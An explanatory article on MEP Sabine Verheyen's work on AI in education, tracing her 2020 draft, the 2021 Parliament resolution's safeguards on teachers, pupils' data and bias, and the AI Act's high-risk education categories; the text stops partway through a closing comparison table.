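# Sabine Verheyen on AI in schools: teachers, children's data, bias and high-risk uses

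## Verheyen's role and her own draft of July 2020

Sabine Verheyen is a German Christian Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since 2009. She is a member of its centre-right group, the European People's Party. In 2021 she chaired the Culture and Education Committee, which deals with schools, culture and media. She was also the rapporteur for Parliament's resolution on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector, so she drafted the committee's text and negotiated changes to it. She has been Parliament's First Vice-President since July 2024.

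Schools can use AI to fit exercises to individual pupils, spot learning difficulties early and cut paperwork, and some institutions have used it in admissions. These uses raise questions about children's data, biased results and who decides on a pupil's future. Verheyen took up the subject in 2020, before the EU had a law on AI. Her draft report of 30 July 2020 (the 2020 draft) is her own text, but many other members rewrote and extended it before Parliament adopted the resulting resolution on 19 May 2021 (the 2021 resolution). The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, followed in 2024 and is the only one of these texts that creates legal duties.

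### How an own-initiative report comes about

Verheyen was writing an own-initiative report, which Parliament produces without a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The rapporteur writes a draft, and the other committee members propose amendments. Other committees with a stake in the subject send opinions, which list passages they want in the text. The rapporteur then looks for compromises with the shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file for the other political groups. The committee votes on the result, and then the full Parliament does.

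Members tabled 583 amendments across the committees, 252 of them to Verheyen's draft itself, according to Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records. The Civil Liberties, Internal Market, Legal Affairs, and Women's Rights committees sent opinions. Not everything that other members added was a reaction to her draft, since members of the Internal Market Committee had tabled 120 amendments to their own opinion by 15 April 2020, before her draft existed. The Culture and Education Committee's finished text is the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021), dated 19 April 2021. In the final committee vote, 25 of the 29 members present voted for it. The full Parliament adopted it a month later in a single vote, by 623 to 12 with 61 abstentions.

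Even with a majority of that size, an own-initiative resolution is not legally binding. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law, and both Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must then approve it. An own-initiative resolution does not go through this process. In the closing paragraph, Parliament instructs its President to forward the text to the Council and the Commission. The Commission replies in writing but does not have to act on the requests.

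A further limit applies to schools, because the member states decide what schools teach and how school systems work. Verheyen defended that division of powers in November 2020, when she co-signed an amendment to a different resolution on education. The amendment, reproduced in Parltrack's *25 Amendments of Sabine VERHEYEN related to 2020/2135(INI)*, describes teaching content and school organisation as a national competence that must remain one, but leaves room for European tools and supporting policies.

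### The four paragraphs on education

The European Parliament published the draft in German as *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bildung, der Kultur und dem audiovisuellen Bereich* (2020). It has 19 paragraphs, and paragraphs 3 to 6 deal with education.

In paragraph 3, Verheyen says Europeans need stronger digital skills before AI can be used in education. She asks the Commission to make AI-related skills a main priority of its next Digital Education Action Plan, the EU's programme for digital teaching and learning.

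Her central claim, in paragraph 4, is that the learning benefit of AI depends on how teachers use it to meet their pupils' needs and their own, not on the AI itself. She therefore says developers must involve teachers in designing their products, so that the products suit real classrooms.

If the benefit of AI lies in how the teacher uses it, an untrained teacher will get little out of even a good system. Paragraph 5 is therefore about training teachers in the skills they need to use AI in a way that makes pedagogical sense.

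In paragraph 6, Verheyen turns from schools to the labour market. She wants more highly qualified AI specialists and a future workforce that can cope with an AI-driven economy. She encourages the member states to add AI skills to their courses and set up special programmes for AI developers.

The requests in these paragraphs are modest. Only two of the four paragraphs address an institution that could act on them, the Commission in paragraph 3 and the member states in paragraph 6. The demand that developers involve teachers does not specify who should enforce it, and the paragraph on teacher training does not specify who should organise or pay for the courses.

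### The explanatory statement

An explanatory statement follows the draft. Rapporteurs argue in their own name in these statements, and the committee does not vote on them, so this one is the best evidence of Verheyen's own views on AI in schools in 2020.

Verheyen believed AI was radically transforming learning and teaching. Her examples were AI tutors, textbooks with customised content, algorithms that work out the best teaching method, and learning environments that adapt to the user and can give early signs of dyslexia or of a pupil's risk of dropping out. She called personalised learning the cornerstone of AI in education. Each pupil would get teaching suited to their abilities, needs and difficulties, and teachers could follow each pupil's progress closely.

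Verheyen writes that personalisation requires collecting, using and analysing large amounts of personal data. She warns that the current lack of access to data on pupils and students will probably prevent the successful use of AI in education. She concludes that it is therefore essential to make the collection, use and sharing of data safe and transparent, and to keep learners' data confidential. She does not ask for looser privacy rules, and she does not explain how her conclusion follows from the lack of access. Most likely, she saw good protection as the way to get the data, since schools and parents will hand over information only to systems they trust.

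Verheyen's warning best fits AI systems that learn from data, but she does not distinguish them from other kinds of AI. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in education* (Tuomi, 2020), a briefing that the committee had requested for her report, distinguishes these newer systems from the knowledge-based systems behind most educational AI of the preceding decades.

Verheyen sees little chance that machines will replace teachers in the near future, but she thinks the spread of AI will force a rethink of what teaching is and require a good deal of retraining. She notes, without citing a source for either figure, that fewer than 40% of teachers in the EU had taken courses on using information technology in the classroom during their initial training, and that 42% of the EU's population lacked basic digital skills. These low starting levels explain the order of her paragraphs, since lessons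 in basic digital skills had to come before anything specific to AI. She adds that training should also make teachers aware of the dangers of AI.

The education part of the statement covers those dangers in one sentence, which says that any wide use of AI in schools should give priority to the risk of bias and to data storage.

### What the draft leaves out

The 2020 draft does not call for AI in education to be treated as high-risk, ban biometric identification in schools or set a rule about who decides on final grades. It does not mention parental consent or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Pupils' data is prominent in the explanatory statement but absent from the four education paragraphs. The only treaty article Verheyen cites at the head of the text is Article 167, on culture. Irena Joveva, the shadow rapporteur of the liberal group Renew,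 and five colleagues added Articles 165 and 166, on education and vocational training, in the first amendment.

Two paragraphs come closer to a safeguard, though both cover education, culture and media together and neither contains a specific rule. In paragraph 1, Verheyen warns that poor, outdated, incomplete or wrong data can lead to faulty predictions and so to discrimination. In paragraph 2, she asks for attention to ethical and legal questions such as the transparency and accountability of algorithms.

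In her explanatory statement, Verheyen demanded a clear legal framework for the algorithms that recommend films and series, to protect cultural and linguistic diversity. She asked for nothing comparable for algorithms that assess children. In the summer of 2020, she saw AI in the media as something to regulate and AI in schools mainly as a matter of skills.

Verheyen negotiated the safeguards that were added to her draft, then voted for the committee's report with all of them in it. A first draft is a starting point for negotiation, and rapporteurs know that the other groups will add to it, so the absence of these safeguards from hers does not show that she opposed them. The draft is evidence of her priorities, but only weak evidence of the limits she would have set.

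The finished resolution has 96 paragraphs, and its education chapter takes up twenty of them (30 to 49), compared with four in Verheyen's draft. The other members made the whole text five times as long, but education's share stayed at about a fifth. Much of what they added to the education chapter limits what AI may do.

### Who added the safeguards

The rules on teachers' control came from the Socialists and Democrats, the centre-left group. The European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2020), the committee's official list of amendments, attributes amendment 121 to Ibán García del Blanco, the group's shadow rapporteur, and four colleagues. They wanted teachers to supervise any use of AI with pupils, and no AI system to take a final decision on a student's educational opportunities, such as a final evaluation, without full human supervision. Both demands went almost word for word into paragraph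 43 of the resolution. The same paragraph contains a sentence from the Internal Market Committee, whose rapporteur was the Green member Kim Van Sparrentak, on people always being able to control and correct a system's decisions. The Civil Liberties Committee contributed a reminder of the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

García del Blanco's group also wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace teachers. The English wording is in Parltrack's *Activities of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2020/2017(INI)*. Amendment 133 rules out AI as a substitute for in-person education, especially in early childhood. Amendment 123 would have replaced Verheyen's sentence that the benefit depends on how teachers use AI with a statement that the teacher's role is irreplaceable. The committee kept both, with the guarantee in paragraph 34 and Verheyen's sentence in paragraph 35.

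Verheyen had written that the benefit depends *not* on AI itself but on teachers. In the resolution it depends "not only on AI itself", which gives the technology some credit. Joveva's group of liberals and the conservative Dace Melbārde had each proposed this change. Melbārde also weakened the duty on developers, who now have to involve teachers "where possible". Other additions made the paragraph stricter. Marcel Kolaja, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, proposed that schools deploy only trustworthy systems that public authorities and civil society can audit. Members of Verheyen's own group added that the technology should suit each learner's age and development.

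Teacher training, the other idea that was plainly hers, expanded but kept the same aim. Victor Negrescu proposed AI courses for teachers of all subjects across Europe. Parltrack's *38 Amendments of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2020/2017(INI)* records that Joveva and her colleagues asked for handbooks and guidelines.

The opinion of the Civil Liberties Committee, under the liberal rapporteur Ondřej Kovařík, allows the processing of minors' data only if the data is completely anonymous or a parent or guardian has consented. The Culture and Education Committee adopted this rule in paragraph 44. Parltrack's *Activities of Paul TANG related to 2020/2017(INI)* contains an earlier version of the idea. Tang, who followed the opinion for the Socialists and Democrats, wanted private companies to share minors' data only in anonymous form. Other members may have tabled similar texts, so the credit is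 probably not Tang's alone. In the same amendment, Tang also asked for an infrastructure through which AI applications and public researchers can share data. The Legal Affairs Committee had asked for better protection of both teachers' and pupils' data, but paragraph 44 covers only children's data.

The biometric ban has a similar history. Tang asked the Commission to consider an absolute ban on facial recognition in public spaces and educational premises. The Civil Liberties Committee chose a narrower ban, which covered automated biometric identification on educational and cultural premises unless the law allows it. Paragraph 45 repeats that wording. The Legal Affairs Committee, by contrast, thought that image recognition could improve teaching, and wanted schools to use recognition software only for educational purposes, never to monitor who enters the building. The Culture and Education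 Committee did not adopt that version.

The safeguard against bias is the only one with a basis in Verheyen's own paragraphs, but the other committees changed her explanation of the cause. Verheyen attributed discrimination to defective data. The Civil Liberties Committee pointed out that data can also be biased because it reflects discrimination that already exists in society. A school system could hold complete and accurate records of past results, and a model trained on them could still mark down the pupils whom schools had always marked down. Better record-keeping, which Verheyen's paragraph 1 recommends, would not prevent this. The resolution contains both explanations, in paragraphs 5 and 7. The Women's Rights Committee, whose rapporteur Maria da Graça Carvalho belonged to Verheyen's group, called for training for educators who deal with AI, so that they can recognise and correct gender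 discrimination.

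## What the 2021 resolution asks for on teachers, pupils' data and bias

The Culture and Education Committee adopted the resolution on 16 March 2021 with no votes against and four abstentions. The plenary adopted it by 623 votes to 12, but Parltrack lists only a single vote on the whole text, so the result doesn't show how many members supported any one demand.

EU Reporter's *AI technologies must prevent discrimination and protect diversity*, a reprint of Parliament's press release, includes Verheyen's statement after the committee vote. She spoke of inclusion, non-discrimination, multilingualism and cultural diversity, and wanted developers to train AI on inclusive data, but did not mention schools.

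On 18 May, the day before the plenary vote, Verheyen said that "Artificial Intelligence is a good servant but a bad master", in the EPP Group's *Regulated Artificial Intelligence is the future of education and culture* (2021). She said AI could help to identify the needs of a child with learning difficulties, for example, but a qualified teacher should always oversee the assessment.

In the debate late that evening, recorded in the European Parliament's *Az ülések szó szerinti jegyzőkönyve* (2021), Verheyen said teachers must be able to correct an AI system's decisions at any time, for instance when it assesses pupils. She added that AI must never replace teachers, especially in early childhood education. She also opposed classifying the whole education sector as high-risk.

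Verheyen's 2020 draft contained no rule on who takes the final decision. By May 2021 she had clearly adopted the principle that people must keep control and the final decision. A rapporteur who presents a report speaks partly for the committee, but she introduced this closing point as her own opinion.

### Teachers' training and authority

In paragraph 30, Parliament treats digital and media skills as a precondition for using AI in schools. It wants training for teachers to spread AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. According to paragraph 32, teachers should learn what these technologies are, how people use them, and how to use them properly and lawfully. In paragraph 36, Parliament calls for digital teaching to be part of every teacher's education, with courses available throughout their careers, and for teachers to understand both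 the possibilities and the limits of AI.

Paragraph 32 also makes the doubtful assumption that younger people already have a basic notion of these technologies because they grew up with them. Using a phone every day does not teach a pupil how a system ranks or grades people. In paragraph 30, Parliament itself asks for special help with digital education for children in precarious situations.

Paragraph 30 of the resolution urges member states to buy digital equipment for schools with EU funds, but the passages on teacher training don't specify who should pay for it. Verheyen went further in her statement to the EPP Group, saying that member states must use EU and national funds for both equipment and the training of all European teachers.

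Parliament bases the guarantee in paragraph 34, that AI will not replace teachers, on the skills young children learn through them, such as empathy, cooperation and good study habits. The guarantee is easy to apply to a school that closes a class and hands out tablets, but Parliament offers no test for much harder cases, such as a school that moves one maths lesson a week to practice software with an assistant in the room.

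The resolution's strongest demands, in paragraph 43, are for human control: teachers must supervise any AI used with pupils, people must always be able to correct a system's decisions, and no system may take a final decision, such as a final grade, "without full human supervision".

Paragraph 43 could support a system in which teachers decide each grade or one in which they can only correct the system's grades, because Parliament does not define full supervision. A teacher who decides must judge the work before there is a grade, whereas a grade that a teacher can only correct stands until somebody objects, and a busy teacher may never review it. A teacher who reads every script would satisfy the paragraph, but a school might argue that a teacher who signs off a list of 150 grades does too.

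The GDPR leaves a similar gap. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based *solely* on automated processing. A school could try to avoid the rule by adding a token human step. Parliament's demand for "full" supervision sets a higher standard, at least on paper. Teachers can meet it only if they have the time and training to disagree with the system, so it depends on the training in paragraph 36.

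### Consent and the legal bases for pupils' data

Parliament recalls in paragraph 16 that the GDPR binds anyone who deploys AI, and that AI can affect children's data in particular. In paragraph 44, it says that schools and companies must respect data minimisation (using no more personal data than a purpose requires) and purpose limitation (not reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one). It also says that children and parents should receive clear information about how others may use the children's data.

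The same paragraph contains the Civil Liberties Committee's rule that minors' data must be either anonymous or covered by parental consent. Parliament "strongly recalls" this as something the GDPR already requires, but the GDPR does not require it.

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and one of them is enough:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
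- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- legitimate interests, where the person's own interests do not override them

All six legal bases can in principle apply to children's data. A state school usually records attendance or marks as part of its legal task of educating children, so it does not need a parent's permission for each entry. Warwickshire County Council, an English local authority, advises its schools that as public authorities they cannot use legitimate interests as a basis for their tasks, which leaves them with the other five.

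In its *Taking photographs data protection advice for schools*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects publicly funded schools to rely on public task as their legal basis in most cases. The advice concerns photographs and British law, which kept the GDPR's public-task basis after the country left the EU. But even for photographs, where many parents would expect a consent form, the regulator does not start from consent.

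Consent also has a particular weakness in schools, because it counts only if people give it freely, and a family may not feel free to refuse a school. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, warns in its guidelines *Children’s Data Protection in an Education setting* (2020) that consent may be invalid where power is unequal, notably between a public authority and an individual, and that the imbalance is greater still for a child. Routine processing should therefore usually have another basis, set out in law.

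The mistake probably comes from Article 8 of the GDPR, which requires consent "given or authorised by the holder of parental responsibility", almost the same words as in paragraph 44. But Article 8 applies only when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, and only if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Parliament extended the requirement to all processing of all minors' data.

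As a wish for future law, paragraph 44 is clearly attractive, because it would give parents a veto over AI systems that schools now choose without them. But the drawback would be serious, because a school would need consent even for its register and could not lawfully keep one if that consent was not freely given. Relying on the public task as the legal basis avoids this problem. The processing must still be necessary for the task, and families can object to it.

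### Individual teaching and data minimisation

In paragraph 33, Parliament says that the real objective of AI in education should be to make education "as individualised as possible". Each student would get a personal path and materials that fit their strengths and weaknesses. Verheyen had acknowledged in her explanatory statement that this requires large amounts of personal data, and in paragraph 44 Parliament asks schools to keep such data to a minimum.

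The two aims are compatible if the school defines its purpose narrowly. Minimisation sets no fixed limit on the amount of data. Software that picks the next exercise on fractions needs a pupil's earlier answers on fractions, and perhaps the time the pupil took. It does not need the pupil's address, the parents' occupations or a record of behaviour in other lessons. With a purpose this specific, a school can say which data is necessary and delete the rest.

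The aim of being "as individualised as possible" has no natural stopping point. Almost any further fact about a child might improve the fit a little, so a company could defend almost any data collection as necessary. Data minimisation then restricts very little. Parliament does not say whether individualisation or minimisation should take priority.

A system cannot tailor exercises to a pupil it cannot recognise from one lesson to the next, so anonymity does not help here. Under paragraph 44, children would therefore get individual teaching only if their parents consented. That conflicts with paragraph 31, in which Parliament wants these tools to be available to all social groups.

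In paragraph 43, Parliament asks for the data that AI applications in education use and produce to be shared with the relevant public authorities, with respect for copyright and trade secrets. The request comes from the Internal Market Committee, whose opinion is annexed to the European Parliament's report. The committee had specified that the data should be used to develop curricula and teaching practices, and had required compliance with data protection rules, but paragraph 43 includes neither condition. The GDPR still applies, as paragraph 16 makes clear, but compliance with its purpose limitation rule is hard to check without a stated purpose.

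### Technology companies and biometric identification

In paragraph 44, Parliament expresses serious concern that schools depend more and more on a few private companies with a dominant market position for these systems. It wants scrutiny under EU competition rules, support for smaller firms, and investment in European IT companies. Kim Van Sparrentak, who had drafted the Internal Market Committee's opinion, told the plenary that 70% of Dutch primary schools were "Google schools". She also warned of companies that harvest pupils' personal data through educational software.

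Dependence on one supplier makes parental consent even weaker. Once a school has moved its homework, messages and marks to one platform, a parent who refuses consent cuts the child off from much of school life. Competition rules may give schools more suppliers to choose from, but they do not give parents a choice after the school has bought a product. The Council of Europe places the duty on the school instead. It says children should not have to enter into a contract with an e-learning provider, and the school should process their data under its own written contract with the company.

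In paragraph 45, Parliament recommends banning biometric identification, such as facial recognition, "unless its use is allowed by law". This exception weakens the ban considerably. Article 9 of the GDPR already prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless one of a limited set of conditions applies. If "allowed by law" includes those conditions, paragraph 45 bans only what was already illegal. The ban would change more if Parliament meant that a specific law must permit the system, because a school could then no longer rely on consent.

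Data protection authorities had largely closed that route for schools under the existing law. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Protecting Children's Digital Rights in Schools* describes two experiments, in Sweden and France, in which schools used facial recognition to monitor students. One used gates that identified students by their faces and scanned for unknown visitors. Both schools relied on the students' explicit consent, which the authorities rejected because of the imbalance of power between student and school. In both cases they found breaches of Article 9 and of the minimisation rule in Article 5.

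Paul Tang, the Socialist member who had asked for an absolute ban, told the plenary that the report meant no more online proctoring and no more cameras on school premises. The wording does not go that far, because software that watches a student during an exam at home is not used on educational premises, and an ordinary security camera does not identify anyone automatically.

### How skewed data and learner profiles produce unfair results

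Paragraph 6 lists the grounds on which AI may discriminate, including sex, ethnic or social origin, language, property and disability. Paragraphs 5 and 7 attribute this discrimination to defective data and to data that accurately records an unfair society. Parliament therefore asks for training data that is as broad as possible and for a review of the outputs (paragraph 7). It also asks for a review of the training data itself, so that systems do not reinforce stereotypes (paragraph 42).

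Marcel Kolaja, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, gave the European Parliament an example of the second cause. A technology faculty trains a system on the profiles of its past graduates and uses it to evaluate applications. Few of those graduates are women, so the system may treat being a woman as a sign of a poor match and reject good candidates, even if every record in the data is correct. Deleting the field for sex would not necessarily help, since the system could pick up the same pattern from attendance at a girls' school or a hobby typical of women.

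Verheyen told the plenary that developers should not train AI on data that reflects existing inequality or discrimination. This is stricter than paragraph 7 and nearly impossible in education. Almost any set of past grades reflects differences in income, language and schooling, so a developer who followed it literally would have little data left to train on. Parliament's request for broad data and a review of the results is more practical.

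Recital AD, in the introductory part of the resolution, warns of stereotyped models of learners' profiles and behaviour, a danger typical of personalised teaching. A system with little data on a new pupil will estimate the pupil's level from the results of pupils with similar data. If those pupils did badly, the new pupil gets easier exercises and never has the chance to solve a hard one, so the new data seems to confirm the low estimate. The recital also warns that AI can scale up bad teaching practice. A widely used product can make the same mistake in thousands of classes that a teacher with low expectations makes in one.

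### England's exam grades in 2020

In the debate, Van Sparrentak gave the example of how A-levels, the exams that decide university entry in England, were graded in summer 2020. The case, which the resolution does not cite, illustrates how accurate data about a group can produce an unfair result for one person.

The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Teachers sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. For all but small groups, the exam regulator Ofqual worked out how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in earlier years. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking instead of using the predicted grades directly.

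Suppose 60 pupils at a school took maths over the previous three years, and 20 take it in 2020. The figures are invented and the calculation is simplified.

| Grade | Earlier pupils (of 60) | Share | Grades available in 2020 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A | 3 | 5% | 1 |
| B | 12 | 20% | 4 |
| C | 24 | 40% | 8 |
| D | 15 | 25% | 5 |
| E | 6 | 10% | 2 |

The strongest pupil in the class has done A* work all year, and the teachers predict an A*. The school has no A* to give, so this pupil receives an A. The second pupil, with a predicted A, receives a B. At another school of the same size, where 15% of earlier pupils earned an A*, three pupils would get one. An equally good pupil ranked third there would receive one grade higher than the best pupil at the first school.

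Ofqual also adjusted for how well the year group had done in earlier exams. Suppose this raised the first school's expected share of A* grades by two percentage points. In a class of 20, that is 0.4 of a pupil, still too little for a single A*. The adjustment reflected the class as a whole, so one exceptional pupil could hardly change it.

Van Sparrentak told the plenary that artificial intelligence had determined the results and had systematically marked up pupils from expensive private schools. Ofqual used a fixed statistical formula, not a system that learns from data. The formula did not reward private schools as such, but it relied wholly or partly on teachers' predictions for small classes, which had too few past results to use and were more common in private schools. Those predictions were generally higher than the formula's grades. After days of protest, the government gave pupils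 their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

Paragraph 43 would have helped the pupil in the example only if "full human supervision" means supervision by someone who can judge the individual pupil and overrule the result. People designed, tested and approved the formula, so in a loose sense they supervised it fully, but the teachers who knew the pupil's work could not change the grade before it came out.

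### What human review can and cannot correct

A teacher with the pupil's script in hand is well placed to catch and correct individual errors in AI marking, such as a misread answer or a correct solution marked down because it uses an unusual method.

Small errors that always fall on the same group are much harder to catch. Suppose a system marks essays out of 20 and gives pupils who write in their second language one mark too few on average. Two careful teachers can differ by one mark on the same essay, so a teacher who checks a single essay has no reason to change the system's mark. The bias shows up only when someone compares many essays. For example, teachers could mark 200 essays without seeing the system's marks, then find that the system matches their marks for native speakers but gives the other pupils one mark less on average.

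A teacher who sees the machine's mark first may be swayed by it, so the review adds little. Marking first and comparing afterwards keeps the teacher's judgment independent, but takes up most of the time the system was supposed to save. Teachers can be biased too, which is why Parliament suggests in paragraph 7 that AI could also help to identify human bias. In England, a teacher who ranked a pupil too low would have lowered that pupil's grade even if the formula had no faults.

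Schools therefore need checks on the system as a whole as well as the teacher's review of individual cases. In paragraph 27, Parliament calls for regular independent audits of AI applications, supervised by independent authorities. In paragraph 17, it also calls for a right of appeal against automated decisions by public bodies, so that a pupil can challenge a wrong grade without waiting for an audit to identify a pattern of errors.

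## From the call for high-risk treatment to the AI Act's education category, 2020 to 2024

The resolution contains three different positions on whether AI in education is high-risk. In recital R, Parliament says AI in the education sector "should be classified as high risk". In paragraph 12, it calls on the Commission to include education in the rules for high-risk applications. In paragraph 42, it asks the Commission only to assess the level of risk to find out whether education belongs under those rules.

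Like other recitals, recital R gives a reason, not a request. Paragraphs 12 and 42 do make requests, but the two are inconsistent. If the Commission followed paragraph 12, it would not need the assessment in paragraph 42. Verheyen opposed high-risk status for the whole sector, so paragraph 42 is the closest of the three to her view.

### Where the three wordings came from

In its February 2020 white paper on AI, the Commission had suggested classifying an application as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were to be expected and if the particular use was also likely to cause them. Its examples of such sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.

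Two of the committees that sent opinions on Verheyen's draft wanted to add only part of the education sector. In its opinion, annexed to the European Parliament's report, the Civil Liberties Committee invited the Commission to include the sector "limited to areas posing significant risks". That limit already appears in Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Olivier CHASTEL related to 2020/2017(INI)*, so it came either from the draft opinion or from Chastel, a Belgian liberal. The Internal Market Committee wanted the Commission to include "certain AI applications", such as those that involve certification or sensitive personal data.

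The Culture and Education Committee adopted the Internal Market Committee's two reasons: education's contribution to the public good and the sensitivity of learners' data. Both appear in paragraphs 12 and 42, without the limits. The Internal Market Committee had asked the Commission to consider education when assessing which uses to cover, and to include certain applications. The Culture and Education Committee probably split this passage in two, which would explain the contradiction.

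Parliament had been more precise in its resolution on the ethics of AI, drafted by Ibán García del Blanco and adopted on 20 October 2020, seven months before the resolution based on Verheyen's report. Its annex named education as a high-risk sector and the grading and assessment of students as a high-risk use.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, five weeks after the Culture and Education Committee voted on its report. By the time the full Parliament adopted the resolution on 19 May, the Commission had already answered the question in paragraph 42, so the resolution cannot have caused the proposal's education category.

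The ethics resolution is a more plausible influence, since the Commission cites it in recital 5 of the proposal. The citation doesn't prove that the education category came from the resolution. The Commission gives its own reason for the category in recital 35: such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

The Commission listed two uses of AI in education as high-risk:

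- determining access to educational and vocational training institutions, or assigning people to them
- assessing students, and assessing participants in tests commonly required for admission

A list of this kind had already been proposed when Verheyen told the plenary in May that she opposed high-risk status for the whole sector. Her position was compatible with the proposal, but recital R of her committee's report went well beyond it.

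### The 2022 committee opinion

The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The Culture and Education Committee could only send them proposed changes, in an opinion that the Green member Marcel Kolaja drafted.

The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) added two uses to the list: deciding which study programme or areas of study a student should follow, and monitoring students during tests to detect prohibited behaviour. It also replaced "vocational training" with the broader "training". Kolaja justified the additions by pointing to the growing use of AI in education. "It makes a huge difference whether you pass the exam or not," he said in Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence* (2022).

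The committee adopted the opinion on 15 June 2022 by 24 votes to 0, and Verheyen voted in favour. Because the vote covered the whole opinion, it is evidence that she accepted a longer list of high-risk uses, but not that she had asked for one. Her vote was consistent with what she had said in 2021, because the committee was adding uses to a list, not classifying the whole sector as high-risk.

The committee took a milder position on surveillance than Parliament had a year earlier. Parliament had recommended a ban on biometric identification in schools, whereas the committee wrote only that close-range identification there "can also present a high risk", to be determined case by case. It also wanted to classify systems that monitor students' emotions during tests as high-risk, which would have allowed them under conditions.

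### The four uses in the final Act

The AI Act became law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024. It allows a high-risk AI system only if the system meets requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, such as a school that uses it. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 3 covers education and vocational training. A system is high-risk under point 3 if its provider intends it to:

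- (a) determine access or admission to institutions, or assign people to them
- (b) evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
- (c) assess the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
- (d) monitor students during tests and detect prohibited behaviour

The AI Act's wording on exam monitoring is almost identical to what the committee proposed in 2022. The Act does not keep the choice of study programme in the form proposed, since point (c) covers the level of education and not the subject. It also leaves out the broader term "training".

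The European Commission explains how it reads these four points in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It applies them to public and private institutions, from early childhood to adult education, and reads (a) as also covering assignment to a course within an institution. This restores part of what the committee wanted. A website that suggests degree programmes to school leavers is still not covered, because the student is free to apply anywhere.

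The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The authorities that enforce the Act are likely to follow the guidelines, but the courts do not have to.

### The exceptions and why profiling removes them

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. One of four conditions must apply. The European Commission gives examples from education for each:

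- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the school year applied for.
- It improves finished human work, for instance by pointing out ambiguous questions in an exam that a teacher has written.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's sudden change in grading, and a person then reviews what it has found.
- It prepares an assessment, for instance by indexing and translating the documents in an application.

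The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt from the high-risk category. Requiring a person to approve the results is not enough for an exemption, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A grading system therefore stays in the category even if a teacher approves each grade.

No exception applies if the system profiles people. Profiling, as defined in the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, interests or behaviour. The rule makes sense because each of the four conditions assumes that the system leaves it to someone else to evaluate the person. The Commission expects that systems under point 3 will often involve profiling. One of its examples is software that assigns children to schools by home address, siblings and parental status.

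### Six school systems and their classification

A system that ranks applicants to a university is high-risk under (a), even if staff make the final choice. Its provider could not claim the exception for narrow procedural tasks, because the Commission excludes systems that score or rank from it. A chatbot that only explains the entry requirements is not high-risk.

Essay-marking software is high-risk under (b) if its marks count towards a final grade, even if the marks are for coursework during the year or the software only proposes them for a teacher to confirm. The Commission distinguishes this *summative* assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from *formative* assessment, which helps a pupil improve. The same software would therefore fall outside the category if its provider intended it only for feedback on practice essays.

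The adaptive tutor, which picks each pupil's next exercise based on earlier answers, is the hardest case to classify. In the draft guidelines, the Commission places such tutors outside the high-risk category because they support learning and generally make no final decisions about a pupil's path. A tutor would fall under point (b) if it also produced reports that the teacher used for final grades, and under point (c) if it recommended a beginner or advanced class.

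This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the law. An adaptive tutor evaluates what a pupil has learned and uses the result to steer what comes next, which is almost exactly what the second half of (b) describes. The Commission omits that half when it summarises (b), although elsewhere it mentions personalised learning paths as one purpose of evaluating outcomes. Until the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rules on this, a provider of adaptive tutors can't be sure that its product is exempt.

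Exam surveillance is high-risk under (d), whether students take the exam in a hall or at home. The Act therefore regulates but does not ban the online proctoring that Paul Tang had declared finished in 2021. Software that checks homework for plagiarism is outside (d) because it does not monitor students during tests.

One of the Commission's exceptions is doubtful. It covers a case in which a human supervisor suspects a student of cheating and uses an AI system to confirm the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving work that a human has already finished, but the supervisor has only a suspicion at that point. The system also evaluates the student's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling under the Commission's own definition, and the exception cannot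 apply to profiling.

A lesson-planning chatbot is not high-risk, since it helps a teacher prepare and does not evaluate pupils. Classification is harder if the teacher pastes in thirty essays and asks for grades. It depends on the purpose the provider intended, so being able to grade does not in itself make the chatbot high-risk. Under Article 25, however, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A school that made grading by chatbot its official practice could take on those duties, but it is less clear whether one teacher doing so on their own initiative would.

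Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, for example from pupils' faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators doubted that such systems work, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they were concerned about the imbalance of power in schools and workplaces. On this point, the Act is stricter than the 2022 committee opinion, and the 2021 resolution does not mention emotion recognition.

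### What Parliament asked for and what the Act requires

The duties in the table apply to high-risk systems unless otherwise noted. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, has postponed them.

| Subject | 2021 resolution | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
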